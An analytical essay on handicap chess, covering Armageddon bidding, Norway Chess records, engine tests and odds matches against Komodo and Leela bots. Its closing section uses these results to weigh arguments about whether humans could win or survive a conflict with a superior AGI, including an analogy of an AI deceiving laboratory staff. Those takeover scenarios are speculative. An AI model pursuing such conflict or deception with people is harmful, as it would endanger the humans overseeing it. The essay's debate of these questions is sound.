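Organisers who fix the times in advance have to estimate how much extra time White needs. As far as McShane knows, the usual split of five minutes for White and four for Black is based more on guesswork than evidence. Some events let the players decide Black's time by bidding. White's time is fixed, and each player makes a sealed bid of the time they would accept with Black. The lower bidder plays Black with that amount.

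The 2013 US Championship used slightly different rules, reprinted in The Chess Drum's *2013 U.S. Championships (Round #9)* (2013). The lower bidder chose a colour and started with the time they had bid, while the opponent received 45 minutes. If the bids were equal, the arbiter would flip a coin to decide who chose.

Bids can reveal the value of a draw. Suppose a player thinks Black with 20 minutes is as good as White with 45. If they expect the opponent to bid 25 minutes, they should bid slightly less and get Black with more time than they need. If they expect a bid of 15, they should bid higher and take White. When both players have the same break-even time and know it, they undercut each other until the bids reach that time.

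The table compares three winning bids with two splits that organisers fixed.

| Game | White's time | Black's time | Black's time as a share of White's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman–Kamsky, 2010 (bid) | 60' | 25' | 42% |
| Kamsky–Ramirez, 2013 (bid) | 45' | 19'45" | 44% |
| Nakamura–Carlsen, 2023 (bid) | 15' | 8'58" | 60% |
| Norway Chess (fixed) | 10' | 7' | 70% |
| Typical blitz playoff (fixed) | 5' | 4' | 80% |

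The losing bids in 2013 and 2023 were close to the winning ones. In 2013, Gata Kamsky bid 20 minutes, 15 seconds more than Alejandro Ramirez, according to U.S. Chess Championships' *Kamsky Wins Playoff to Secure 4th U.S. Championship*. In 2023, Hikaru Nakamura bid 8:59, one second more than Magnus Carlsen. The players may have agreed on how much time was fair, but they may also have been good at guessing each other's bids. McShane suspects that Nakamura expected Carlsen to bid nine minutes.

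Black drew in 2010 and 2023 and lost in 2013. In 2010, Kamsky needed the draw to become US champion and got it with only seconds left. He said afterwards that his bid had been too low and that he would now bid around 30 minutes, according to FIDE's *Gata Kamsky Wins U.S. Chess Championship* (2010).

Black accepts a smaller share of White's time in slower games. This may be because players with more time make fewer mistakes and draw more often, which makes draw odds more valuable. Another, simpler explanation is that a grandmaster can play sensibly with 25 minutes, while 42% of five minutes is only about two minutes, very little for a whole game. The bids therefore show how many minutes players will give up for draw odds, but we can't easily convert those minutes into playing strength.

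### The Norway Chess record

Norway Chess, an annual tournament for elite players, has the most useful record of Armageddon games. Since 2019, its players have followed every drawn classical game with an Armageddon game, keeping the same colours. White has ten minutes and Black has seven, with one extra second per move late in the game. In 2026, for example, Anna Muzychuk won an Armageddon game against Bibisara Assaubayeva, the leader of the women's tournament, by drawing with Black (FIDE, 2026).

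Norway Chess' *Breaking Ties* counts 194 Armageddon games through 2025, of which White won 101 and Black 93. That total includes the women's tournament, which began in 2024. It matches the number of drawn classical games in the crosstables, with 156 in the seven open tournaments and 38 in the two women's tournaments. The crosstables for 2026 add another 35 games.

| Tournaments | Games | White won | Black won | Black's share |
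|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2019–2024 | 161 | 80 | 81 | 50% |
| Open, 2025 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| Women, 2025 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 39% |
| Open, 2026 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 40% |
| Women, 2026 | 20 | 6 | 14 | 70% |
| Total | 229 | 116 | 113 | 49% |

Black's share is the percentage of games that Black won or drew on the board. With 229 games, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 56%. White's three extra minutes therefore seem to roughly balance Black's draw odds at this level and speed.

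Shorter runs of games can be misleading. In *Norway Armageddon*, Kaufman (2022) reported that White led 14–2 after 16 games that year. He took this as a sign that White's advantage in chess was larger than most people believed, and suggested Armageddon games at classical speed, with 90'+30" for White and 60'+20" for Black.

If both sides had equal chances, a score of 14–2 or more lopsided, in either direction, would occur about once in 240 sets of 16 games. But Kaufman wrote about the run because it was so unusual, and later results went the other way. Lichess' *Analysing Armageddon Games*, which starts with the 2021 tournament, puts Black's winning rate at 53.4%. It probably stops in 2023, because its figure for Firouzja (one win in seven games) matches his results up to then. That would be about 74 games, including Kaufman's 16, so White would have won only about a third of the others.

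Kaufman also pointed out a selection effect. A stronger player with White is more likely to win the classical game, and then there is no Armageddon game. Players with White in Armageddon games therefore tend to be slightly weaker than their opponents, so the record understates how well White would do against an equally strong opponent.

This effect was small in recent years. In the 30 Armageddon games of the 2025 and 2026 open tournaments, White was rated on average about 8 points lower than Black, a gap worth only about one percentage point in expected score. The effect may have been larger in 2022, when the field's ratings were more spread out.

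The stakes in Norway Chess's Armageddon games are also lower than in a playoff for a title. A classical win at the tournament is worth three points. After a draw, each player gets one point, and the Armageddon game decides who gets another half (*Praggnanandhaa Wins Norway Chess With Stunning 4-Game Winning Streak*, 2026). A player might take risks for half a point that they would avoid with a title at stake.

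### How draw odds change the play

Rao and Kupper's formula assumes that both sides play as they normally would, but the Norway Chess games show that they don't. Lichess's analysis measures how much each move raises or lowers the sharpness of the position, as a rough indicator of risk. Black lowers the sharpness on almost every move, while White takes more risks. This difference is already clear after five moves and grows in the middlegame.

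Black also plays faster. White starts three minutes ahead on the clock, but the average lead falls to about two minutes after 20 moves and just under one minute by move 40. White keeps a small lead after that, even in games that last more than 60 moves.

It is hard to tell which side gains more from these changes. Black's calmer play should produce more draws, but White's risks should produce more decisive games, some of which White wins. A weaker player with draw odds against an engine can play calmly, as Black does, but whether the engine takes risks as White does depends on its contempt setting.

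### Engines and the castling rule

A few extra minutes are not nearly enough to balance draw odds between equal engines. Kaufman recalled tests in which White needed large time odds, especially in slower games or with more processor threads. He suspected that even 10'+5" for White against 2'+1" for Black might not be enough. Another forum member, Ovyron, guessed that White would need about thirty minutes against one. Neither gave test figures, but the reason is fairly clear. A strong engine makes few losing mistakes even with much less time, so its opponent often cannot beat it from a normal starting position.

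Engine testers therefore tried giving both sides equal time and forbidding Black to castle. Castling moves the king to a safer place and brings a rook into play in a single move, so losing the right to castle is a serious handicap. One tester, Stefan Pohl, published sets of openings for this rule in August 2019. In one test, Stockfish and Komodo played 500 games with draws counted as wins for Black, and White won 296–204. With his other three sets of openings, White won between 277 and 287 games out of 500.

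In *AlphaZero No Castling Chess*, Kaufman (2019) thought that Pohl's openings might be the problem, because they came from normal games in which Black could castle. Laskos instead used Komodo to build nearly 500 openings for the new rule. When Komodo played itself from these positions, White won 99 games, Black won 7, and 94 were drawn, so Black won 101–99 under Armageddon scoring.

Laskos and Kaufman then tried other engines and slower games. Fat Fritz, in the table below, is an engine with a neural network.

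| Engines | Time control | White wins | Draws | Black wins | White's share under Armageddon scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo against itself | 1'+0.6" | 99 | 94 | 7 | 50% |
| Komodo against itself | 4'+2.4" | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Komodo against itself | 5'+3" | 111 | 108 | 5 | 50% |
| Stockfish against itself | 1'+0.6" | 98 | 96 | 6 | 49% |
| Fat Fritz against itself | 1'+1" | 177 | 185 | 8 | 48% |
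| Stockfish against Fat Fritz | 1'+0.6" | 58 | 42 | 0 | 58% |
| Komodo against Fat Fritz | 1'+0.6" | 98 | 69 | 9 | 56% |
| Stockfish, Houdini and Komodo | 1'+0.6" | 314 | 216 | 70 | 52% |

In the engines' games against themselves, Black won 2% and survived in 51%. Black was as strong as White but started near the limit of the drawing margin, much as White did in Kaufman's games with a missing pawn.

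White did better when the engines were different. Kaufman had worried that testing an engine against a copy of itself was a flaw, since players do not normally face copies of themselves. When Stockfish beat Fat Fritz 60–40 with no wins for Black, he called the 58–42 split in White's favour "a bit worrisome". Giving the engines more time did not noticeably favour either side.

Most of these engines did not take into account that a draw counted as a win for Black. Komodo came closest, because it has a contempt setting that makes White avoid draws and Black accept them. Laskos raised this setting from 25 to 75 hundredths of a pawn, and White's wins in 200 games fell only from 101 to 99. Kaufman thought that a higher setting pushed both sides towards playing by the Armageddon rule, so the effects cancelled out.

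Testers still disagree about which rule is fairest. In 2019 several engines evaluated the position without Black's castling rights as well beyond the drawing margin, but the results were even, so Kaufman concluded that the evaluations were wrong. In a January 2026 exchange with jkominek, he gave more weight to the evaluations. An advantage of about 1.2 for White would mean a score of roughly 75–25, which he considered unacceptable. He prefers a milder rule that forbids Black only from castling kingside, which he expects to bring the evaluation close to 1.00.

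Jkominek counted 10,238,400 engine games under Armageddon scoring, and White won 49.5%. But these games started with some of the pieces shuffled, and they combined four sets of castling rights. In two of the sets Black could still castle queenside, and in two White could castle only kingside. The overall result could be close to 50% even if some sets favour White and others favour Black, so it does not settle the disagreement.

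It is also unclear whether a rule that is fair for engines would be fair for grandmasters. In 2019 Kaufman expected human players to score well over 50% with White, because they would rather attack than defend a bad position. Jkominek thought the rule might favour Black instead, because grandmasters are able to play for a draw and White would be under pressure to win. In 2026 Kaufman suspected that humans and engines differed very little in this respect. No grandmasters seem to have tested any of these castling rules in serious play.

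### When only one side is strong

Draw odds are worth more when both players are stronger. Three extra minutes for White can balance them in a ten-minute game between grandmasters, but a game between equal engines needs a starting position that brings White close to a forced win. This is consistent with Edmund's finding that the draw parameter rises with the players' average rating.

Draw odds help a player much less against a far stronger opponent. If 55% of games between equals are drawn, draw odds raise a player's chance of taking the game against an equal from 22.5% to 77.5%. For a player who is 800 points weaker, the same formula gives a rise of only three percentage points, from 0.3% to 3.3%.

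Kaufman made a similar point about his engine tests. If the two engines were a thousand rating points apart, he wrote, the stronger one would win every game with either colour. White and Black would then each win half the games, and the rule would look fair even though draw odds never saved the weaker engine. An equal score for White and Black can therefore measure the size of the concession only when the players are close in strength.

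Carlsen's record at Norway Chess shows that skill matters a lot in Armageddon even when the rating gap is much smaller. According to the crosstables, he won 29 of his 35 Armageddon games there from 2019 to 2024, or 83%. He was rated about 100 points above his average opponent, which would predict a score of only about 64%. Norway Chess puts his performance rating in these games above 3000.

In 2025 he won only two of six. If his true chance in each game was still 83%, he would do that badly about 1% of the time. If it was 70%, which is consistent with his earlier record, he would do that badly about 7% of the time. So he may have been somewhat lucky before 2025 and unlucky that year, although stronger opponents or poor form could also have contributed. He won two of three in 2026, while Vincent Keymer, ranked seventh in the world, lost all eight of his.

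## Material odds and engines trained to avoid draws

Draw odds leave the starting position equal. With material odds, the engine starts without a knight or a rook, so the human is winning before the first move and the engine has to survive. A draw is then partly a success for the engine, although the human has also avoided losing.

The human also has more room for error. Kaufman put the drawing margin at about 0.7 of a pawn, and a knight is traditionally worth three pawns. At knight odds, the human can lose about 2.3 pawns of advantage before the win is gone and about 3.7 before the position is lost, so a player who needs only a draw can lose roughly 60% more through mistakes than one who needs a win. At queen odds, with a queen worth nine pawns, the figures are 8.3 and 9.7, a difference of 17%. These estimates are crude because an engine's evaluation is not a simple count of material, but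 they suggest that settling for a draw helps less as the handicap grows.

### Komodo's matches

Komodo played Nakamura four games in January 2016, with a different handicap in each. ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016) gives the games with notes by Kaufman. Nakamura drew the three games in which he had extra material and lost the fourth, in which he had several free moves instead. His win rate was 0% and his survival rate was 75%, about the same as the survival rate of Rybka's opponents with extra material in 2007 and 2008.

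In the first game, Komodo started without its f7 pawn and gave up two more pawns for an attack. It ended up ahead, but Nakamura drew with a fortress. In the third, at odds of a rook for a knight, Nakamura had a huge advantage, but Komodo drew by perpetual check. Kaufman wrote that no grandmaster had yet beaten Komodo at that handicap in 11 attempts.

Kaufman also criticised Komodo for exchanging its knight for Nakamura's last piece in the first game, which made the draw too easy. He wrote that engines choose moves as if the opponent will find everything they find, which is a poor assumption in a handicap game. Most of the later improvements removed this assumption in some way.

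Benjamin got the same result in a similar match against Komodo in 2017, losing the first game and drawing the other three, as Copeland reported in *Komodo Coasts To Victory Over Benjamin*.

The Australian grandmaster David Smerdon did far better with an extra knight. In April 2020 he won five games against Komodo and lost one, playing with 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move. According to Doggers's *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*, it was the first formal rapid match on record in which a grandmaster received knight odds. Smerdon's rating was about 900 points below Komodo's, so under the Elo formula he would have been expected to score about half a point in 100 games without the extra knight.

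Smerdon explains in *Knight Slays Dragon* how he did it. In the first game he blundered the extra piece back almost immediately and lost. After that he tried to exchange pieces at almost every opportunity, even when other moves were objectively better. In the second game he gave up two pawns to get the queens and a pair of rooks off the board. In the last three he used the Stonewall Dutch, an opening in which Black's pawns block the centre from the start. The blocked centre protected his king and left Komodo few tactics, and each exchange made the extra piece count for more.

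This is close to the anti-computer play that mostly led to draws in games that began with equal material. With an extra knight, the same approach leads to winning endgames, although Smerdon needed 103 moves to finish one of them.

### From contempt to a new kind of search

The Leela team launched LeelaKnightOdds, a bot that anyone can challenge on Lichess, in November 2023. At first it was ordinary Leela with a strong contempt setting, which made it search as if it were rated 3300 and the human 2800 (Leela Chess Zero, *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*).

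The bot's early 2024 settings, given in Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, still scored a draw as half a point, so contempt worked by raising the expected score from playing on. Suppose Leela is a knight down and its expected score against an equal opponent would be only 5%. If contempt raises the estimate to 55%, Leela should turn down a draw it would otherwise take.

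The bots therefore don't avoid draws in every position. Their settings are meant for a human who would score 50% at the given handicap. If the opening goes well for the human, the engine's expected score falls below half a point, and it often allows an early draw by repetition, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*.

Contempt adjusts the evaluation of a position but not the network's suggestions about which moves to examine, so the Lc0 project recommended searching at least 10,000 positions for it to work properly. Networks trained on normal chess also played badly with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that they often played as if missing bishops were still on the board and neglected the resulting pawn weaknesses.

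In 2024 volunteers began training networks specifically for handicap games. They started from existing Leela networks and trained them on knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). Lucario6607, one of the volunteers, explained in a reply to Kaufman in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that because each engine always played the same colour, the network learned odds play for one colour and human play for the other. The search could then look for moves that humans were likely to miss. Each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games.

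A network trained this way is also less likely to simplify. Kaufman thinks the side with less material should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because being behind 8 to 9 in material is better than being behind 4 to 5. Avoiding exchanges makes the bot harder to steer into the kind of endgame Smerdon reached.

The bots still played worse when they searched longer. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, explained that a deep search found a good answer to every trick, so the engine rated every move as hopeless and chose the one that would last longest against another engine. The team therefore limited the search to about 20,000 positions per move at knight odds, which took roughly one second, and to 800 at queen odds.

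The solution was search-contempt, which Joshi invented and Kaufman (2025) announced in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots* on 27 February 2025. Leela's normal search gives more and more of its visits to the opponent's best replies as it runs. Search-contempt stops this shift after a fixed number of visits to each position where the opponent is to move. From then on, the search keeps choosing the opponent's replies in the same proportions, however good or bad they turn out to be. The engine can therefore keep improving its own play without making its imagined opponent any stronger.

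Suppose a risky move wins if the human plays the natural reply and loses if they find a better one. If 60% of the early visits went to the natural reply, search-contempt keeps the value of the risky move at about 0.6, so Leela chooses it over a draw worth 0.5. A normal search would move its visits to the better reply until the risky move was worth almost nothing, and Leela would take the draw.

Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

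| Positions searched per move | Win percentage, normal search | Win percentage, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The paper does not separate the other games into draws and losses, so the table doesn't show how often the opponent survived. Joshi also had Leela play 100 games against itself at each of several settings. With a very high limit, which amounts to a normal search, both sides quickly exchanged pieces and drew most games. With a limit of a single visit, decisive games outnumbered draws by more than 2.5 to 1. Some of the decisive games came from weaker play, because each side relied on mistakes that the other might not make.

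The upgrade raised the bots' rating against humans online by about 150 points. Volunteers have since made the bots search further once the human no longer has a winning position, which is when the deeper search should help most.

### Results at knight and rook odds

The table gives the main results from the human side. Every opponent from Navara onwards is a Leela bot.

| Human and opponent | Time control | Won–drawn–lost | Win rate | Survival rate |
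|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knight odds** | | | | |
| Smerdon–Komodo, 2020 | 15'+10" | 5–0–1 | 83% | 83% |
| Three matches against Komodo Dragon | 15'+10" | 10–8–3 | 48% | 86% |
| Navara, March 2024 | 3'+2" and slower | 6–2–2 | 60% | 80% |
| Lenderman, 2024 | 15'+10" | 2–2–14 | 11% | 22% |
| Liang, December 2024 | 3'+2" and slower | 1–7–6 | 7% | 57% |
| Benjamin, January 2025 | 60'+30" | 2–5–1 | 25% | 88% |
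| Caruana, January 2025 | 3'+2" | 0–1–8 | 0% | 11% |
| Nakamura, 2025 | 3'+2" | 1–2–13 | 6% | 19% |
| **Rook odds** | | | | |
| Nakamura, 2025 | 3'+2" | 2–5–7 | 14% | 50% |
| Top-50 grandmasters, 2025 | Mostly 3'+2" | 9–11–39 | 15% | 34% |
| Jerusalem, November 2025 | 90'+30" | 5–8–18 | 16% | 42% |

The best comparison of the bot before and after it got a specialised network is between the grandmasters David Navara, who played it before, and Awonder Liang, who played it after. They had almost identical ratings, and both played more than half of their games at 3'+2". Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Navara won 60% of his games and survived 80%, while Liang won 7% and survived 57%. As in the level matches of 1997 to 2006, wins fell much more than survival when the engine got stronger.

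The other knight-odds matches show the same pattern less clearly. Excluding games at 3'+2", humans won 17 of 31 games (55%) and survived in 26 (84%) before the new network, and won 5 of 30 (17%) and survived in 15 (50%) after it. Aleksandr Lenderman played more than half of the later games, and his match had only two draws.

Benjamin's eight games in January 2025 were the first knight-odds match between an engine and a grandmaster at a time control slower than rapid. Kaufman reported in a discussion with Blass (2025) that Benjamin won the first two games, lost one and drew five. Benjamin was then rated 2473, well below his peak of 2620, but he had prepared with many practice games.

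Benjamin won two of the first three games and drew the other. The team then raised the bot's search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions, and he scored four draws and a loss in the remaining games. As Kaufman acknowledged, the decline in Benjamin's results may have been chance. In the last game, Leela drew an endgame that it should have lost.

At 3'+2", the bot now beats the best humans almost every time at knight odds. Nakamura planned to play only three games in 2025, but he kept going in the hope of a second win and lost ten in a row. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, pointed out that Nakamura's 12.5% score was still much better than the 4% that other top-50 players scored in 80 games. None of them won a game, so they must have drawn six or seven, a survival rate of about 8%.

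According to Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura expected rook odds to make more of a difference, but he lost that match too, by 9.5 to 4.5. Compared with knight odds, his win rate rose by 8 percentage points and his survival rate (wins plus draws) by 31. If draws had counted as wins for him, he would have tied the match.

The bot that starts without its queen is weaker, but even very strong players usually lose to it when they have only one minute for the whole game. Kaufman counted 446 such games against players with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000, near the top of the human scale. The humans won 58, drew 50 and lost 338, so they won 13% of the games and survived (won or drew) in 24%. Some of these games probably ended in stalemate. One player with about 1,400 games against the queen-odds bot wrote in the discussion of Kaufman's million-game post that he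 had often fallen for stalemate tricks in completely winning endgames.

### Thinking time and playing strength

The engine moves almost instantly in all these games, so a slower time control gives extra time only to the human. Two players have results at different speeds against much the same bot:

| Player, at knight odds | Time control | Won–drawn–lost | Win rate | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
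| Liang | 3'+2" | 0–4–6 | 0% | 40% |
| Liang | Slower games | 1–3–0 | 25% | 100% |
| Benjamin, practice | 10'+3" | 1–14–62 | 1% | 19% |
| Benjamin, match | 60'+30" | 2–5–1 | 25% | 88% |

Benjamin had about seven times as much thinking time in the match as in practice, and he survived more than four times as often. Kaufman (2024) reported the practice results before the match and warned that time pressure had decided many of those games. Kaufman had first proposed 90 minutes for each game, but Benjamin thought an hour would do as well. Benjamin said that with an extra knight he mostly had to make sure he had overlooked nothing, since many different moves would keep the win.

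In Jerusalem, seventeen players rated between 1900 and 2463 took rook odds at 90'+30". Leela Chess Zero checked their moves with Stockfish, using Lichess's accuracy score for each game. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, while some players drew with 94% or less and others lost with 90–92%. Drawing therefore seems to have required less precision than winning. But the accuracy score also depends on how the game went, so it isn't an independent measure of how hard each result was to achieve.

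Kaufman has used results like these to estimate break-even ratings, the FIDE ratings at which a human should score 50%. His estimates for classical games are about 2400 for rook odds and 2600 for knight odds. He adds about 100 points for games at 45'+30", and also adds 100 if the pieces start in shuffled positions, which prevents the human from preparing an opening like Smerdon's.

Leela's performance rating at rook odds is much higher at blitz speeds. Calculated from its score and its opponents' ratings, it was 2321 in Jerusalem at 90'+30" and 2909 against the top-50 grandmasters at 3'+2". Kaufman therefore estimates that the faster time control lowers human performance at rook odds by about 600 points, somewhat more than the usual estimate of 500 for normal chess. However, the two groups had no players in common. Twelve of the seventeen players in Jerusalem were between 12 and 23 years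 old and were probably stronger than their ratings. If so, Leela performed better than 2321 there, and the true difference is smaller.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* covers weaker players and bigger handicaps. It sorts games by the pieces Leela started without, the human's Lichess rating and the time control. The writer thinks the results are biased towards Leela, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who lose keep trying. Many also copy Leela's fast play and waste their extra time. Because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available, some people may resign early, which would lower the survival rate.

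One commenter on that post, who had played only about 15 normal games of chess in their life, played nine games against Leela, which started without its bishops and knights. They lost seven, drew one by stalemate and won the last, so they won 11% of the games and survived in 22%. They did it by exchanging pieces until Leela had few moves left and they could check each one for danger.

### If a draw were enough

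A break-even rating counts a draw as half a success, so a human who needs only to avoid defeat can have a lower rating. The matches can be rescored in the same way as the draw-odds matches against Rybka to estimate how much lower.

| Match | Human–engine score | Score with draws as human wins | Change in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin, knight odds, 60'+30" | 4.5–3.5 | 7–1 | 294 |
| Liang, knight odds | 4.5–9.5 | 8–6 | 180 |
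| Nakamura, rook odds | 4.5–9.5 | 7–7 | 130 |
| Jerusalem, rook odds | 9–22 | 13–18 | 99 |
| Nakamura, knight odds | 2–14 | 3–13 | 83 |
| Top-50 grandmasters, rook odds | 14.5–44.5 | 20–39 | 79 |
| Lenderman, knight odds | 3–15 | 4–14 | 62 |

If a draw counts as a success for the human, the break-even rating in Jerusalem falls from 2321 to about 2220. Kaufman's estimates for knight odds and rook odds are 200 points apart, so settling for a draw was worth about half the difference between a knight and a rook. The effect is larger in Benjamin's match because he drew more than half of his games. The fair handicap therefore depends on the human's goal, and Kaufman's estimates are too high for someone who only wants to survive.

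As with the Rybka matches, the humans would probably have played differently if a draw had been enough. Strong players who want to win often turn down a repetition that the bot would allow, while weaker players accept the early draw. Leela Chess Zero uses this to explain why the bot performed better against stronger opponents in Jerusalem, where its performance rating against them was 2417.

The results from Jerusalem do not clearly support that explanation. The weaker players drew less often (3 of 14 games, or 21%) than the stronger players (5 of 17, or 29%), but there were too few games to rule the explanation out. The organisers gave prize money for draws as well as wins, which made a draw more attractive than in most of the other games.

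By contrast, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games against a bot that gave up its queen for a knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman added a second per move to the clock. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, eventually won the prize, scoring 20–14 overall. The runner-up, Felix Xie, scored 25–32.

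The post doesn't separate wins from draws, but a player's survival rate is never lower than their score. Xiong therefore survived at least 59% of his games, and Xie at least 44%.

Participants said it was fairly easy to draw, because Leela would generally allow a repetition while it was still far behind. But draws alone would never have put them ahead, so they had to decline the repetitions. Leela also used methods that humans use against engines. It often aimed for a closed position in which its opponent could not see how to win without giving back material. Players who won needed more than 70 moves on average.

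A second challenge opened in March 2026, with Leela starting without its two knights. The prize goes to the first player to hold an overall lead with at least ten wins, so draws again help little.

### A player who aims for draws

Pablo Restrepo, a Colombian amateur who plays on Lichess as Catecan, plays for draws against the odds bots. In an exchange with Restrepo (2025), Kaufman wrote that he didn't think anyone else was generally doing this.

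Restrepo played 14 games against the rook-odds bot in July 2025, just after Nakamura had played the same number. He drew five and lost nine, so he won 0% of his games and survived 36%, compared with 14% and 50% for Nakamura. The difference in survival is small enough to be chance, even though Nakamura was one of the best blitz players in the world and Restrepo's Lichess blitz rating was 2082.

Playing mostly as White, he put his pawns on the same squares as in a Stonewall, waited for Leela to push its own pawns until the position was blocked, and then shuffled his king between two squares. His pawn formation left the engine with no safe way to open the board. One draw took 125 moves. In another, Leela gave up a bishop for two pawns to break in, but then repeated moves.

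Without this method, he should have drawn almost no games. A player rated 2082 is 827 points below Leela's performance of 2909 in rook-odds blitz, and the Elo formula gives an expected score of 0.85% at that gap. Even if that score came entirely from draws, he would draw only 1.7% of games, or about one in 60. The Leela team values having White at only about 100 points in odds chess.

Restrepo reported the result himself, and two of the five draws he posted were one-minute games, so the match may have mixed time controls. He had also played thousands of games against the queen-odds bot, and few people would be as familiar with how it plays. Still, his result is the best evidence that a human playing only for a draw could survive more often than the other matches suggest.

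The approach probably works less well when Leela gives up less material. At knight odds, bullet players drew 20 of nearly a thousand games, about 2%, and won none. Most of those draws came from a single grandmaster. Many of the other players may have been playing to win, but the bot also gains less by allowing a repetition when it is only a knight down.

The programmers could also make survival harder if people began to play this way. Leela has a draw-score setting, separate from contempt, and a value of −1.0 makes a draw count as a loss for White, the colour the bots usually play. A bot with that setting would no longer accept an early repetition. In a blocked position it would have to give up material to make progress, and a human who would otherwise have drawn could then lose, or could win, as Nakamura did against Rybka.

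## What handicap chess can and cannot show about humans and AI

Restrepo stopped trying to win and played only for draws. People who use chess in arguments about AI rarely consider that option. They usually ask whether humans could win a conflict with an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Only some of their arguments still hold when the question is whether humans could survive such a conflict.

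### Losing to a superior opponent

Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur chess player facing a grandmaster. He saw no point in discussing the details because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent", as titotal quotes him.

An amateur can't expect to survive either. titotal puts his own FIDE rating at about 1100 and his chances of winning at 1 in 500 against a master, 1 in 24,000 against Carlsen and 1 in 1.3 million against Stockfish. He got these figures from the Elo formula, so they are expected scores, in which a draw counts as half a point. Even if all his points came from draws, he would survive only about one game in 650,000 against Stockfish.

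Experts can survive against a far stronger player even when they rarely or never win. Benjamin won none of his eight games against Rybka at draw odds but drew two, and Chinook's human opponents at checkers won 5% of their games and avoided losing in 96%. Miles's argument therefore rules out survival only if we also assume that humans would handle a conflict with an AGI as badly as an amateur plays chess.

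One commenter on the version of titotal's post on the forum LessWrong accepts that premise and argues from draws. The commenter notes that a person could draw at tic-tac-toe against AIXI, a theoretical model of a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. Intelligence matters more in chess, but the commenter would not be surprised if all players above some level drew with each other, however unequal they were, which is the ceiling model again. The physical world is much more complex than either game, and the commenter compares humans in it to a four-year-old playing a third game of chess who keeps forgetting the rules.

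Erik Hoel (2021), in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, draws the opposite conclusion about complexity. He thinks intelligence often matters less as games become more complex, because small unpredictable effects add up and numbers and resources count for more. In chess, however, he writes that one of the world's best players could "at most hope for a tie" against an imagined AI 100 times smarter than humans, and might never get one.

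These two views disagree about how the value of intelligence changes with complexity, and chess provides evidence at only one level of complexity. A fair test would keep the difference in ability fixed and make the game more complex. The existing results don't come from such a test. For example, Tinsley and Lafferty survived so often at checkers partly because Chinook was about as strong as they were.

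### An extra queen

titotal's answer to Miles was that an amateur can beat a superior opponent with enough extra material. He played Stockfish 14 at its highest level on Lichess, where it had one second per move.

| Stockfish started without | Games | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | 9 wins, 1 loss |
| Two bishops | 4 | 2 wins, 2 losses |
| Rook | About 50 | 1 win, at least 1 draw |
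| Knight | A few | All losses |

At queen odds he exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual piece values he started with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. If each side lost all its bishops and knights, he would have 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to attack with. This did not work as well at rook odds, because a rook usually stays in the corner until late in the game, so he had to survive the opening with little more than equal forces.

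At rook odds, he needed about 20 games for his first draw and about 30 more for his first win. These games are very weak evidence that surviving with a draw was easier than winning, because he reports only one draw and one win, and he was learning as he played.

titotal concluded that at some level of disadvantage, no amount of intelligence is enough. If people discovered a rogue AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity and computers, they might have that much of an advantage. He acknowledged that his games say very little about how large it would have to be.

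*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes a similar argument with numbers. It estimates AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and values each pawn at about 200 rating points, so AlphaZero without its queen should play like someone rated 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then beat it reliably.

Critics of titotal's experiment objected that Stockfish was not designed to give odds. In the 2023 discussion, the commenter lc made the same criticism of Stockfish that Kaufman had made of Komodo, that it chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply. lc compared Stockfish to an AI that needs a laboratory to build a weapon but never sends the instructions, because it assumes the staff are as intelligent as it is and would realise what they were making. lc also suggested using online games to train an engine that could trick human players.

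Games against Leela's odds bots soon confirmed the objection. One commenter, rated about 2100 on Lichess in fast games, beat Stockfish 16 at rook odds on the first attempt but lost badly to Leela at queen odds, a much larger handicap. Another put the queen-odds bot's Lichess rating between 2000 and 2900, depending on the time control. titotal was rated 1600 in rapid games. Even against a bot rated 2000, the Elo formula gives him an expected score of about 9%, compared with the 90% he scored against Stockfish.

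The numerical estimate of 1500 was also much too low. In March 2025 Kaufman judged that in games at 5'+3", a typical player rated 2400 would come out slightly ahead of the queen-odds bot and one rated 2300 slightly behind. The estimate was therefore off by 800 to 900 points at that speed, although the error would be smaller in slow games.

titotal's basic claim survives, since some handicap is always large enough. Typical players rated 2400 still come out ahead at queen odds, and Hoel is surely right that he could beat a superintelligence that had only its king and pawns. But we can't infer from chess how large an advantage humans would need. At queen odds, the rating a human needed to break even rose from below 1100 to over 2300 because programmers taught an engine to exploit human mistakes. Kaufman thought there had to be limits, but wrote that "we keep blowing by what we thought those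 limits were".

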